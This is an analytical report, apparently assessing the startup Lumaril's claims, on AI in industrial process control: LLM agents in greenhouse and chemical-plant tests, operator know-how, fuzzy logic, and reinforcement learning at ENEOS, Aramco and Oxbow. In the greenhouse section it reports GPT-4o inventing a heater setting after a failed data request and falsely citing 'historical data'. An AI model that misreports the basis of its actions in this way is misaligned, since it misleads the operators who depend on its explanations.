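Lux Capital also says that Lumaril is bringing generative AI to industrial systems, which suggests that the product uses language models in some way. They would be better suited to reading alarms, manuals and operators' notes than to calculating a heater's power thirty times a minute. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a design that fits Lux's wording. In that design, software turns plant data into labelled events, language-model agents respond with commands in a fixed format, and a digital twin, a software copy of the equipment, connects the agents to the real controls.

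Rasheed and colleagues let GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose the heater and fan settings in their greenhouse. The model followed the target temperature reasonably well even without extra tools. Giving it past data or a prediction model changed how it used the heater but didn't reliably reduce the error. Operators could change its priorities in plain English. When the researchers asked it to use the fan less, it did, though some versions then struggled to cool the greenhouse.

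One failure shows why a convincing explanation does little to protect against mistakes. The researchers asked for 31 °C when the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C and the room at 22.6 °C, and told the model to use data from an earlier experiment. The data request failed, but the model made up a setting, with the heater at 75% and the fan on, and cited "historical data" as its reason. The fan would have drawn in cooler air while the heater was warming the box. The mistake would do little harm in a greenhouse this small.

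In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) ran a harder test on a simulated plant that makes acetone and separates it by distillation. They created 20 scenarios with faults such as failed pumps, leaks and lost cooling. The agents could change the set points of eight control loops, adjust the feed rate, start spare pumps and request a few other operations. They couldn't retune the loops or bypass the safety system. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

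Without any extra check on their decisions, three of the four language models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) each cut the number of stops to seven. With checks, the number ranged from five to eight, so the checks made little difference for these models. They mattered far more for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which had 13 stops with no check and 15 when a second call to the same model reviewed each decision. Fixed rules about evidence, hazards, authority and procedures cut that to seven, but the version with rules also changed how the agent planned and wrote its proposals.

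Continuous adjustment is closer to what Lumaril promises, and two of the three checks did help there. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted. The plant stopped nine times with no check, eleven times with a language model as reviewer, and five times each with the fixed rules and with a digital twin that simulated the next 30 minutes before each action. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the distillation column was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level. The controls then drew out even more liquid, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, when it would have lasted about 36 minutes with no agent.

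Vyas and Mercangöz retested six failures after giving the models extra material, including an operating manual, and found no consistent improvement. In several trials, the models kept proposing to pump more liquid out of the drum while it was draining.

The simulation also helped the agents by pausing while they made decisions, which a real plant can't do. GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds on average without checks, but Mistral 7B with the digital twin took 405 seconds, almost seven minutes. The plant stopped about seven minutes after one of the pump failures, so a correct decision at that speed might have come too late. The digital twin was also a perfect copy of the simulated plant, an advantage no factory will have. On the other hand, these are small models and much stronger ones are available, so the results are better evidence about how to check an agent than about the best that language models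 can do. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

For now, language models may be more useful for work that the plant doesn't have to wait for. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes earlier systems that answer operators' questions and draft pieces of control code. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, often recommended suitable PID gains on its first attempt and could run on a single graphics processor. Its developers say it isn't ready for a plant because they haven't yet tested it with sensor noise, equipment limits and other ordinary problems. If Lumaril does update control logic, drafting the changes offline would be a sensible way to start, because an engineer can spend hours testing a draft in simulation before loading it into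 a PLC.

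## Earlier attempts to capture operators' know-how

Lumaril's founders argue that operators know much about running a plant well that nobody has written down, and that they are retiring faster than plants can replace them. If the founders are right, software that learns from these operators must do so before they retire.

### Are operators retiring faster than plants can replace them?

US production workers are only slightly older than the workforce as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* lists an average of 7.9 million of them in 2025, with a median age of 42.5. About 24% were 55 or over, compared with 23% of all workers in the bureau's totals.

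A larger share of production workers are aged 55 to 64 (18.6%, compared with 16.3% of all workers), and a smaller share are 65 or over (5.5%, compared with 7.0%). Production workers may retire earlier because the work is physical. If so, factories will lose a somewhat larger share of their workers to retirement in the next decade than other employers will, but this is hardly a crisis.

The average hides large differences between jobs.

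| Occupation | Workers | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| All US workers | 163.5 million | 23% |
| All production workers | 7.9 million | 24% |
| Stationary engineers and boiler operators | 108,000 | 36% |
| Crushing, grinding, mixing and blending workers | 71,000 | 27% |
| Chemical processing operators | 55,000 | 16% |

Chemical operators do some of the work that Lumaril most wants to automate, and they are younger than average. People who run extruders for materials such as food, rubber and glass appear much older, with 7,000 of the 17,000 aged 55 or over. But a national survey reaches few people in such a small occupation, and the bureau doesn't publish a median age for any group of fewer than 50,000 people.

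Manufacturers as a whole are replacing the people who leave. They hired 288,000 people in July 2026 and lost 286,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Makers of nondurable goods, which include chemicals, plastics, food and refined oil, hired 111,000 people and lost 124,000. They also lost more people than they hired in July 2025, 135,000 against 128,000, but in June 2026 they hired as many as they lost.

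Vacancies in nondurable goods fell over the same year, from 172,000 to 151,000, so this is weaker support for Lumaril's founders than it seems. Employers struggling to replace people would normally have more vacancies. Some were probably choosing to run with fewer staff. The July 2026 figures are also preliminary and include office workers as well as operators.

Retirement accounts for only a small part of this turnover. About 5.1 million people across the economy left their jobs in July, and 350,000 of them, or about 7%, left because of retirement, death, disability or a transfer within their company. Managers who worry about losing know-how have at least as much reason to worry about a good operator who leaves at 38 for better pay as about one who retires.

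The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) shows production jobs falling by 0.4% between 2025 and 2035 as factories automate. The Bureau still expects about 867,700 openings a year, largely to replace people who leave these occupations permanently. Plants will therefore have to train many newcomers, which is a better argument for Lumaril's product than a shortage of workers.

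These projections can't show whether a shortage is coming, because the bureau assumes that the supply of workers will match demand. It also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, which is doubtful given how fast AI is improving.

None of these figures measure what workers know. Suppose a plant has 20 operators with an average of 15 years' experience. Five operators with 30 years each retire, and the plant replaces them with beginners. The number of operators stays the same, but their average experience falls by half, to 7.5 years. How much this hurts the plant depends on what the retired operators knew and whether they could have passed it on.

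### Knowing more than you can tell

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, coined the term tacit knowledge for things people know but can't fully explain. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a huge crowd without being able to say how.

Polanyi used cyclists as another example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). They stay upright by steering towards the side they are falling to. Polanyi's rule is that, for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist who slows from 20 to 10 km an hour needs a curve four times as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner from falling off.

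Polanyi had also seen the problem in a Hungarian factory, which imported a machine for blowing light bulbs but lacked the skill to run it. The factory failed for a whole year to make one flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working well in Germany.

Operators could easily write down some of their know-how, so not all of it is tacit in Polanyi's sense. An operator may recognise a failing bearing by its sound but be unable to describe what sounds different. The same operator may know that one supplier's pellets arrive damp after heavy rain, which a plant could record with an interview and a notebook for far less than AI costs. Lumaril's founders don't say how much of the missing know-how plants could record this way.

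Machine learning offers a way to capture some of the rest. The economist David Autor, who wrote about "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014, described how software can learn from examples when nobody can state the rules. For instance, it can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs. But the examples have to include whatever the expert noticed, and a plant's records often don't.

### Cement kilns and fuzzy logic

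In the late 1970s, engineers who wanted to capture operators' skill mostly had to rely on what operators could tell them. The cement industry was a good place to try this. A cement kiln is a slowly turning steel tube, often more than 60 metres long, that heats limestone and clay to about 1,450 °C to form hard lumps called clinker. If the material is too cool, some of the lime doesn't react, and the finished cement may later crack. If it is too hot, the kiln wastes fuel and its lining wears out.

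Kilns were hard to describe with equations, and few instruments could survive in the hottest part, so operators watched the flame and the clinker through a window. They also monitored how much effort it took to turn the kiln's tube, because the tube gets harder to turn as the material inside becomes hotter and stickier.

Holmblad and Østergaard, two engineers at the Danish equipment maker F.L. Smidth, modeled how an operator controls a cement kiln rather than modeling the kiln itself. They described the result in *Control of a Cement Kiln by Fuzzy Logic* (1982). Fuzzy logic, which the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, allows a statement such as "the kiln is cold" to be partly true. Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian had already used it in London to run a small laboratory steam engine.

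Some of cement kiln operators' know-how was already in print. *The Rotary Cement Kiln*, a 1972 handbook by Kurt Peray and Joseph Waddell, gave instructions for 27 situations, one for each combination of low, normal or high readings for the temperature in the hottest zone, the temperature at the back of the kiln and the oxygen in the exhaust gas.

A simplified rule shows how such advice becomes a controller. The numbers here are invented:

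If the burning zone is cold and there is enough oxygen, raise the fuel by 2%.

Suppose "cold" is completely false at 1,450 °C, completely true at 1,400 °C, and changes evenly in between, so it is 0.6 true at 1,420 °C. If "enough oxygen" goes from false at 1% to true at 2% in the same way, a reading of 1.8% makes it 0.8 true. Fuzzy logic usually takes the smaller value for "and", so a rule that requires both applies with a strength of 0.6.

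Another rule says to leave the fuel alone if the temperature is normal. At 1,420 °C, "normal" is 0.4 true. The controller averages the two recommendations according to their strength:

(0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0%) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 1.2%

If oxygen fell to 1.3%, "enough oxygen" would be only 0.3 true, and so would the whole first condition. The increase would shrink to (0.3 × 2%) / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.9%. A careful operator would do the same, since fuel burned without enough oxygen produces carbon monoxide and less heat. A simple rule that added 2% whenever the temperature was below 1,425 °C would do nothing at 1,426 °C and give the full increase at 1,424 °C. Mamdani's original method averages whole shapes instead of single numbers, but the effect is similar.

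F.L. Smidth ran its controller on a working kiln in closed loop and reported steadier operation and slightly lower fuel use than under manual control. The company was selling the system it had tested, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The controller's sales record is more convincing, because F.L. Smidth sold versions of it to cement plants for decades, which would have been difficult if it ran kilns noticeably worse than operators did.

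The controller captured what operators could put into words and applied it the same way on every shift. It missed what they saw through the window, except where an instrument reading reflected it. The number of possible rules also grows quickly as readings and levels are added. Three readings with three levels each give 27 combinations, but five readings with five levels each give 3,125, far more than an operator could explain or an engineer could check. Later versions of the F.L. Smidth system added model predictive control and neural networks, which suggests that operators' rules were a good start but could be improved.

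Rules do have the great advantage that other people can read them after the experts have gone. If a plant switches from coal to shredded tyres, an engineer can find the rule that adds 2% more fuel and change the number. Somebody still has to know the right number, and F.L. Smidth had specialists who could visit a plant and adjust its rules.

Lumaril focuses on deep learning models, according to Lux Capital. If a plant changes fuel, an engineer can't update a neural network by editing a rule about fuel. The supplier can retrain the network, but would need examples of good decisions with the new fuel, and the people best able to make those decisions may have retired by then.

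### PepsiCo's snack extruder

Microsoft's Project Bonsai, which grew out of a startup that Microsoft bought in 2018, let experts help design the software's training instead of writing its rules. PepsiCo tried it on an extruder that makes Cheetos.

The extruder forces hot, damp cornmeal through a die. When the pressure drops, the water in the dough turns to steam, the dough puffs up, and a spinning blade cuts it into pieces. If the dough comes out at 500 mm a second and the blade makes ten cuts a second, each piece is 50 mm long. If a new batch of cornmeal makes the dough come out 10% faster, the pieces grow to 55 mm. Speeding up the blade corrects the length, but the puffs may still be too dense or too light. Correcting that means changing settings such as the water or the screw speed, which alters the length again.

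Operators traditionally checked samples by hand at intervals, so a fault could continue until the next check. PepsiCo's system used cameras to measure the product continuously, and the Bonsai software chose the corrections.

Bonsai used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns which actions score well. Software that starts with no guidance wastes much of its practice on settings any operator would know to avoid. To address this, Microsoft used an approach it called machine teaching, in which experts set the goals and limits, divided the job into smaller skills, and chose practice situations that started easy and got harder. An expert might have the software learn to correct density alone before it had to control both density and length. The software practised on a simulated extruder, where mistakes had no real consequences.

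This captures what experts think a beginner should learn first, which neither rules nor records of past settings contain, without requiring the experts to explain every movement of their hands. But the software could learn only from what the simulation included, and act only on what the cameras and sensors measured. For example, a camera can measure the length of a puff but not whether it is pleasantly crunchy.

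Microsoft described successful tests on PepsiCo's pilot equipment and plans for using the system in a production plant. It didn't publish before-and-after figures for scrap or output. The project is therefore good evidence that experts can help train a controller for a real extruder, but it shows almost nothing about how much money this would save. PepsiCo is also a large company with its own researchers and pilot plant, which a small plastics recycler doesn't have.

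Microsoft retired Project Bonsai in 2023, though that doesn't mean the PepsiCo controller worked badly. Some people from Bonsai continued with similar methods at the startup Composabl. But even if a controller keeps running, a customer who has lost the tools that made it can't easily retrain it when the cornmeal, die or recipe changes, as each eventually will. If even Microsoft's customers had this problem, a plant that depends on a young startup should have a written agreement about who gets the software, training data and simulation if the supplier closes.

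### Spreading good practice in customer support

The best measurements of software spreading expert practice come from an office job. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a company that sells business software. An AI assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on earlier chats, with the best agents' chats marked so that it would learn what those agents did differently.

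The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in the output of agents who had just received it with changes among agents who were still waiting. For example, suppose agents who get the assistant go from 2.0 solved problems an hour to 2.5, while those without it go from 2.0 to 2.2. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.3 problems an hour, or 15% of the starting rate. Subtracting the second change removes improvements that would have happened anyway, such as those from an easier month.

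The actual average effect was also 15%. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained roughly 30%, while the most experienced and skilled became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The weaker agents' writing also became more like the stronger agents', which fits the idea that the software was passing on good practice.

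This is much stronger evidence than either factory case. The study covered thousands of people in their normal jobs, had a comparison group and measured the result the same way for everyone. Managers mostly didn't assign the assistant at random, so some bias is possible, but the bias would have to be large to explain the whole gain.

The result supports one part of Lumaril's promise, that software can bring weaker workers closer to the best. It gives little support to the hope that software can outperform the best workers, since the top agents gained little. A plant with many new operators could therefore benefit much more than one with experienced operators on every shift, even if both have the same machines.

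Customer support is an unusually easy place to capture expertise. The chat contains the customer's question, the agent's answer and often the outcome, so the software has nearly all the information the agent had. In a plant, the result of a decision may not appear until minutes or hours later, after several other things have changed. A support agent can also stop a bad suggested reply before it reaches a customer, whereas in closed-loop control a bad set point is sent directly to the machine.

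The assistant still needed good agents to learn from. When the company changes its product, someone has to work out answers to new questions before software can spread them. The best agents supplied that knowledge without extra pay and gained the least from the assistant. A factory that wants its best operators to teach Lumaril's software may have to offer them something in return, especially if they suspect it will replace them.

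When the assistant went offline, agents who had used it still solved problems faster than before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Operators might learn the same way from software in advisory mode. In closed loop, a new operator would get much less practice at choosing settings and would need that skill most when the software failed.

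## Reinforcement learning at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant

Since 2022, software has moved two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which operators used to adjust by hand. It learned the job through reinforcement learning in a simulator, not by copying the operators. The case is therefore useful evidence on whether a chemical plant can hand control to software, but much weaker evidence on whether software can learn from a plant's best operators, as Lumaril promises.

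Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the software. The plant belonged to the materials company JSR until April 2022, when JSR sold its elastomers (synthetic rubber) business to ENEOS, a Japanese oil company. That business became ENEOS Materials.

### The column and its two valves

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for the synthetic rubber in tyres, seals and hoses. Distillation separates liquids by heating them so that the part that boils more easily rises as vapour and the rest runs down to the bottom. Butadiene and the hydrocarbons mixed with it boil at similar temperatures, so separating them takes carefully controlled heat. Some of this heat is left over from other processes at the plant, which makes it cheap but variable, and more expensive steam makes up the difference.

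Operators had to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid in the column at a steady level, because swings can spoil the butadiene. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa hasn't said what each valve does, but the task suggests that at least one regulates heat.

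The plant's staff had tried to automate the valves with their distributed control system and with advanced process control, a term for model predictive control and similar methods. Neither worked well enough, because rain or snow could suddenly cool the equipment and operators had to step in. Yokogawa (2022) attributes this to the methods themselves, saying that PID control works poorly when there are several disturbances at once, and advanced process control when there is rapid vaporisation or a large change in the material. Yokogawa had a new product to promote, but it also sells the older methods, so it had less reason than a startup would to exaggerate their faults.

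### States, actions and rewards

*PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical processes for testing controllers, describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The controller observes the state of the process and chooses an action. The process then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a score, called the reward. Training searches for the policy, the rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over time.

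Yokogawa and Japan's Nara Institute of Science and Technology first tried the method on much simpler equipment. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a test on a training rig in which water runs down through three tanks. A valve controls the flow into the top tank, and the goal is to keep the bottom tank 30% full. The water takes time to reach the bottom tank, so the effect of each valve movement is delayed.

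The state consisted of the three water levels, two flow rates and the valve's position. Every two seconds, the controller chose one of five actions, which changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. The reward was:

R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

Here L is the level in the bottom tank, in per cent. The reward is 3 for a perfect level, 2 for a level of 20% or 40%, and 0 for an empty tank.

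A controller that considered only the next reward would have no reason to start filling an empty tank, since the water takes longer than one step to arrive. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose one valve movement on the column saves steam now but disturbs the level later, earning rewards of 3, 1 and 1. Another earns 2, 2 and 2. With γ at 0.9, the returns are 4.71 and 5.42, so the second movement is better. With γ at 0.3, they are 3.39 and 2.78, so the software would choose the first.

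Each trial on the rig began with an empty bottom tank and lasted 400 seconds. After 30 trials, which took about four hours, the controller had learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the water reached 30%. Takami and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times.

| Controller | Time to reach a stable level | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
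| Reinforcement learning, one reading per step | Not reliably stable | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| Reinforcement learning, four readings per step | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The better version settled in less than half the time the PID controller took because it barely overshot. This is impressive after four hours' practice on real equipment, but Takami and colleagues made the PID controller easier to beat by tuning it with a 1942 method that tends to cause overshoot. Once the level settled, the PID controller was closer to the target. The version with one reading per step did badly, probably because a single reading doesn't show how fast the water is rising. Engineers had to notice this and change what the software measured.

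They also have to choose the reward, which is harder for the column because it has two goals. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute who helped develop the algorithm, calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning. Yokogawa hasn't published the reward it used for the column, but invented numbers show why the choice matters. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each percentage point of error in the level and by 4 for each tonne of steam used. If letting the level drift 1.5 points saves half a tonne of steam, the saving adds 2 to the reward and the error subtracts 1.5, so the software will let the level drift. If the reward falls by only 2 for each tonne of steam, the same saving adds only 1, so the software will hold the level.

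### Why the algorithm needs few trials

The software at Yokkaichi uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Its core comes from Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*. For every state x and action u, the algorithm stores a preference, Ψ(x, u). The higher an action's preference, the more likely the policy is to choose it:

π(u|x) = exp(ηΨ(x, u)) / Σ exp(ηΨ(x, v))

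The sum covers every available action v, and the constant η determines how strongly the preferences affect the choice. When an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state x′, the update rule is:

Ψnew(x, u) = Ψ(x, u) + r + γM(x′) − M(x)

M(x) is the average preference in state x, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each action. The preference rises if the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, M(x′), is greater than M(x), and falls if it is smaller. When the next state is uncertain, the full rule uses the expected value of M(x′).

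The rule adds to the old preference instead of replacing it. Azar and colleagues derived it by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a new policy differs from the previous one, so the policy changes gradually. For example, suppose opening a valve and leaving it alone start equally likely and lead to the same state, but the reward for opening it is 1 higher, and η is 0.5. Each round of updates widens the gap between their preferences by 1, so the probability of opening the valve rises to 62%, 73% and 82% in the first three rounds and to 92% after five.

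If a faulty reading in the sixth round made opening the valve look worse by 1, the probability of opening it would fall only to 88%. A method that relied entirely on its latest estimate would switch to the wrong action. Azar and colleagues proved more generally that the worst-case loss of older methods depends on their largest errors, while that of dynamic policy programming depends on its average error, in which random mistakes partly cancel out. In both cases, the limit is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the error, or 760 times at a γ of 0.95. The proof helps explain why the method learns steadily, but the limit is far too loose to guarantee good control of a real plant.

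The original rule needs a separate preference for every state, which is impossible when temperatures and levels can take any value. Cui (2017) solved this in a doctoral thesis at the Nara Institute, *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. The software estimates the preference for a new situation from similar ones it has already tried, and it stores a new example only if it differs enough from those already stored. For a simulated robot arm with five joints, this method needed fewer than 200 examples, while a regular grid would have needed 1,240,029 points.

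Small policy changes suit kernel methods because the next trial visits situations close to the ones already stored, so the old examples remain useful. With a 40-joint arm, Cui's algorithm succeeded in 77% of runs, compared with 22% and 2% for two other kernel methods that lacked the penalty for changing the policy.

The "factorial" part reduces the number of options the algorithm has to evaluate. Ten valves with five choices each have about 9.8 million combinations, but choosing for each valve separately leaves only 50 options. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tested a closely related algorithm on a simulator of an entire chemical process. If the two valves at Yokkaichi had five choices each, they would have only 25 combinations, so the factorial part probably mattered little there.

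The software needed about 30 learning trials in the simulator, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president. That is very few for reinforcement learning, but it leaves out most of the work, which includes building the simulator, designing the reward and choosing constants such as η and γ. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later paper on the vinyl acetate process, says that tuning such constants takes up much of the time needed to set up a system.

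### From the simulator to the real valves

The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022, with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. Engineers built a simulator of the column from its design information and operating data, and trained the software in it to produce a control policy. They checked the policy against past records to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. The engineers retrained the software if they couldn't explain its behaviour or if the energy saving was unclear.

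The software then spent six months in advisory mode, in which operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and entered those they accepted. This let engineers see how the real column responded to the software's choices. However, operators would have rejected the strangest proposals, so some of the software's behaviour probably remained untested until it took direct control.

Some operators were nervous during the 35-day test. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a set of interviews with plant staff, one of them recalls operators phoning several times to ask if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The staff say that operators are now comfortable with it.

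In direct control, the software set the valve openings, as the operators had, instead of giving set points to PID controllers. The plant therefore had no PID loop to reduce the effect of a bad valve setting. For safety, the plant relied on fixed rules that limited what the software could do, along with its existing alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met. Operators could also turn the software off and return to normal control, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned.

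The fixed limits matter because a reward can only discourage bad actions, not prevent them. If breaking a limit loses 10 points but saves enough steam to gain 12, the software will break it. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes such hard limits as a major remaining challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. At Yokkaichi, the engineers avoided much of the problem by keeping the limits outside the part of the software that learned.

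This careful approach took a year and a half for two valves. In *Smart control, real impact*, Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, criticise advanced process control for typically taking seven or eight months to install. The Yokkaichi project was the first of its kind, and the pandemic forced the two teams to meet online, so later ones should be quicker. But Yokogawa was also connecting its software to a control system it had made itself, an advantage Lumaril will often lack. Lumaril couldn't reach hundreds of plants at the pace of the Yokkaichi project.

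### What the plant gained

The software ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without an operator taking over. The companies had aimed for at least 30 days, and the test ended when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times.

All the butadiene met its specifications, but this isn't evidence that quality improved, because the column already made good product apart from occasional brief upsets. Chemical Processing describes quality during the test as equal to the average in normal operation. If operators had one upset every 60 days on average, at random times, they would have had about a 56% chance of getting through 35 days without one.

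The test resumed after the shutdown and continued for almost a year. During that time, the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C and the composition of the feedstock changed daily. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the software in March 2023. Yokogawa reports that the software cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control, and that all the product still met shipping standards.

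According to a footnote, the 40% cut is relative to the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level" and the emissions corresponding to that steam. The cut in emissions therefore isn't an independent result, and the percentage saving for the whole plant must be smaller. For example, if maintaining the level took 2 tonnes of steam an hour at a plant that used 50, a 40% cut would save 0.8 tonnes an hour, or 1.6% of the total. Yokogawa hasn't published the saving in tonnes or money.

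All these figures come from the supplier and its customer, and they cover one column. The companies didn't switch between software and manual control at random, so other changes may have contributed to the savings. For example, if neighbouring processes supplied more waste heat that year, the column would have needed less steam under either kind of control. The software ran through all the seasons, so weather is a less likely explanation, and 40% is a large difference to arise by chance. The software probably saved a good deal of steam, but the exact percentage is less certain.

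It is also unclear how much of the saving required reinforcement learning. The comparison with manual control measures the benefit of automating the valves, and another automatic controller might have achieved much of the same saving. The staff's earlier failures with conventional methods suggest this wouldn't have been easy, but a team with 18 months, a new simulator and a government subsidy might have done better with those methods too.

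The companies' accounts of what happened after the shutdown aren't entirely consistent. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same control model could stay in use after changes to the plant, and Donepudi and colleagues say that it needed no retraining. But staff said in interviews that a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after Yokogawa had modified the model using what it learned from the first test. Perhaps the old version would have worked and the engineers preferred a better one. Even so, a customer should expect to pay for some maintenance.

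Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the software had been in routine use for more than four years, including through regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's account of the talk. Still, the plant's continued use of the software is the most convincing evidence in this case, because operators could have gone back to manual control at any time and a plant has little reason to keep a troublesome controller to please its supplier.

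The staff interviewed by Yokogawa said that the software kept the level within 5% of its target, and that they wanted to reduce this margin to about 2%. They also hoped to use the software in the plant's polymerisation process, which turns butadiene into rubber and which they expected to be harder to control.

### Aramco's gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation, with several FKDPP controllers working together at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control the removal of acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. A liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the liquid to drive off the gases so that the plant can reuse it.

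As at Yokkaichi, the software trained in a simulator before Yokogawa connected it to the plant's control system. The companies introduced it in three phases, extending it to more sections until it controlled the core of the process. Yokogawa (2025) reports that in early results the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, with far fewer manual interventions.

These savings are smaller than the 40% at Yokkaichi, but they could be worth more at a large gas plant. They are also less certain, because Yokogawa doesn't describe the comparison behind them and was still evaluating the system in detail when it published them. Fadhili is mainly useful as evidence that a second company, in a different industry, was willing to let this kind of software control an important process.

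FKDPP also won a 2025 Vaaler Award, a prize for innovations in the chemical industry. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* says that experienced engineers judge entries on significance, novelty and breadth of use, and that products must be on sale in the United States to qualify. American plants can therefore buy a competing product from a large, established supplier, which matters more to Lumaril than the prize.

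### Learning from a simulator instead of operators

Reinforcement learning relies on a reward rather than on records of operators' good decisions. It also needs somewhere safe to practise, where it can try settings that no operator would risk. This gives it a better chance of outperforming the best operator than software that copies operators has. Staff at Yokkaichi say the software can work both valves at once, which a person can't, and that people can gain new know-how by watching it. Lumaril, by contrast, mainly proposes to pass people's know-how to software.

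The project still relied on the experience of the staff at Yokkaichi, who chose the problem, supplied knowledge of the process and judged whether the software's proposals made sense. But they didn't have to demonstrate the right valve setting for every situation, and the software could have learned from the simulator even if the best operator had already retired.

The drawback is that the software also learns the simulator's errors. Distillation is well suited to simulation because engineers understand its physics well and have the column's design. A recycling line that receives a different mixture of dirty plastic every day would be much harder to simulate, and a small recycler may not be able to afford it. Learning from operators and plant records makes more sense there, although it makes untried settings harder to judge.

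Yokogawa now has a process that would save a lot of engineering when building simulators. As Donepudi and colleagues describe it, deep learning creates a simulator from two years of plant records, and the reinforcement-learning software then trains in it. But this brings back the problem of confounding. Operators add steam when rain cools the column, so if the records omit the rain, the simulator could learn that steam cools the column, and training in it wouldn't correct the mistake. The engineers at Yokkaichi could use the column's design information as well as its records, so four good years there are only weak evidence that a simulator built from records alone would work.

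## AI control at Oxbow and Evonik Oxeno

Oxbow, a US producer of petroleum coke, lets software run its kilns using a model trained on their operating records. This is closer to what Lumaril promises than the Yokkaichi project, where the software was trained in a purpose-built simulator. Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemicals group Evonik, also uses AI to choose settings, but its operators decide whether to enter them.

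### Oxbow's coke kilns

Petroleum coke is a solid, carbon-rich by-product of oil refining. Aluminium smelters use it to make anodes, the carbon blocks that carry current into the smelting bath, but raw coke would shrink and crack as the anodes baked. Companies such as Oxbow therefore calcine it first, heating it to drive out leftover hydrocarbons (volatile matter) and make it denser.

In *The History and Future Challenges of Calcined Petroleum Coke Production and Use*, Edwards describes the usual equipment as a rotary kiln 30 to 85 metres long, similar to a cement kiln. Coke takes 45 to 60 minutes to travel through it and comes out at 1,200 to 1,350 °C. Most of the heat comes from burning the volatile matter inside the kiln, and a gas burner can add more. Raw coke typically contains 9% to 14% volatile matter, so a new delivery can change how much fuel the kiln has. The coke doesn't become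 dense enough for smelters if there is too little heat, while too much heat wastes gas. The exhaust also carries off fine coke particles, which burn instead of becoming product.

According to *Oxbow runs petroleum coke calcining in closed loop*, a case study by the software's supplier, Imubit, the model combines the kiln's operating history with known physics. A controller trained by reinforcement learning sends set points to the existing controls without anyone approving each change, but within limits that plant engineers choose. Imubit doesn't list which settings the software changes, but they probably include the flows of gas and air, since the software is meant to keep the burning zone's temperature and the product's density on target.

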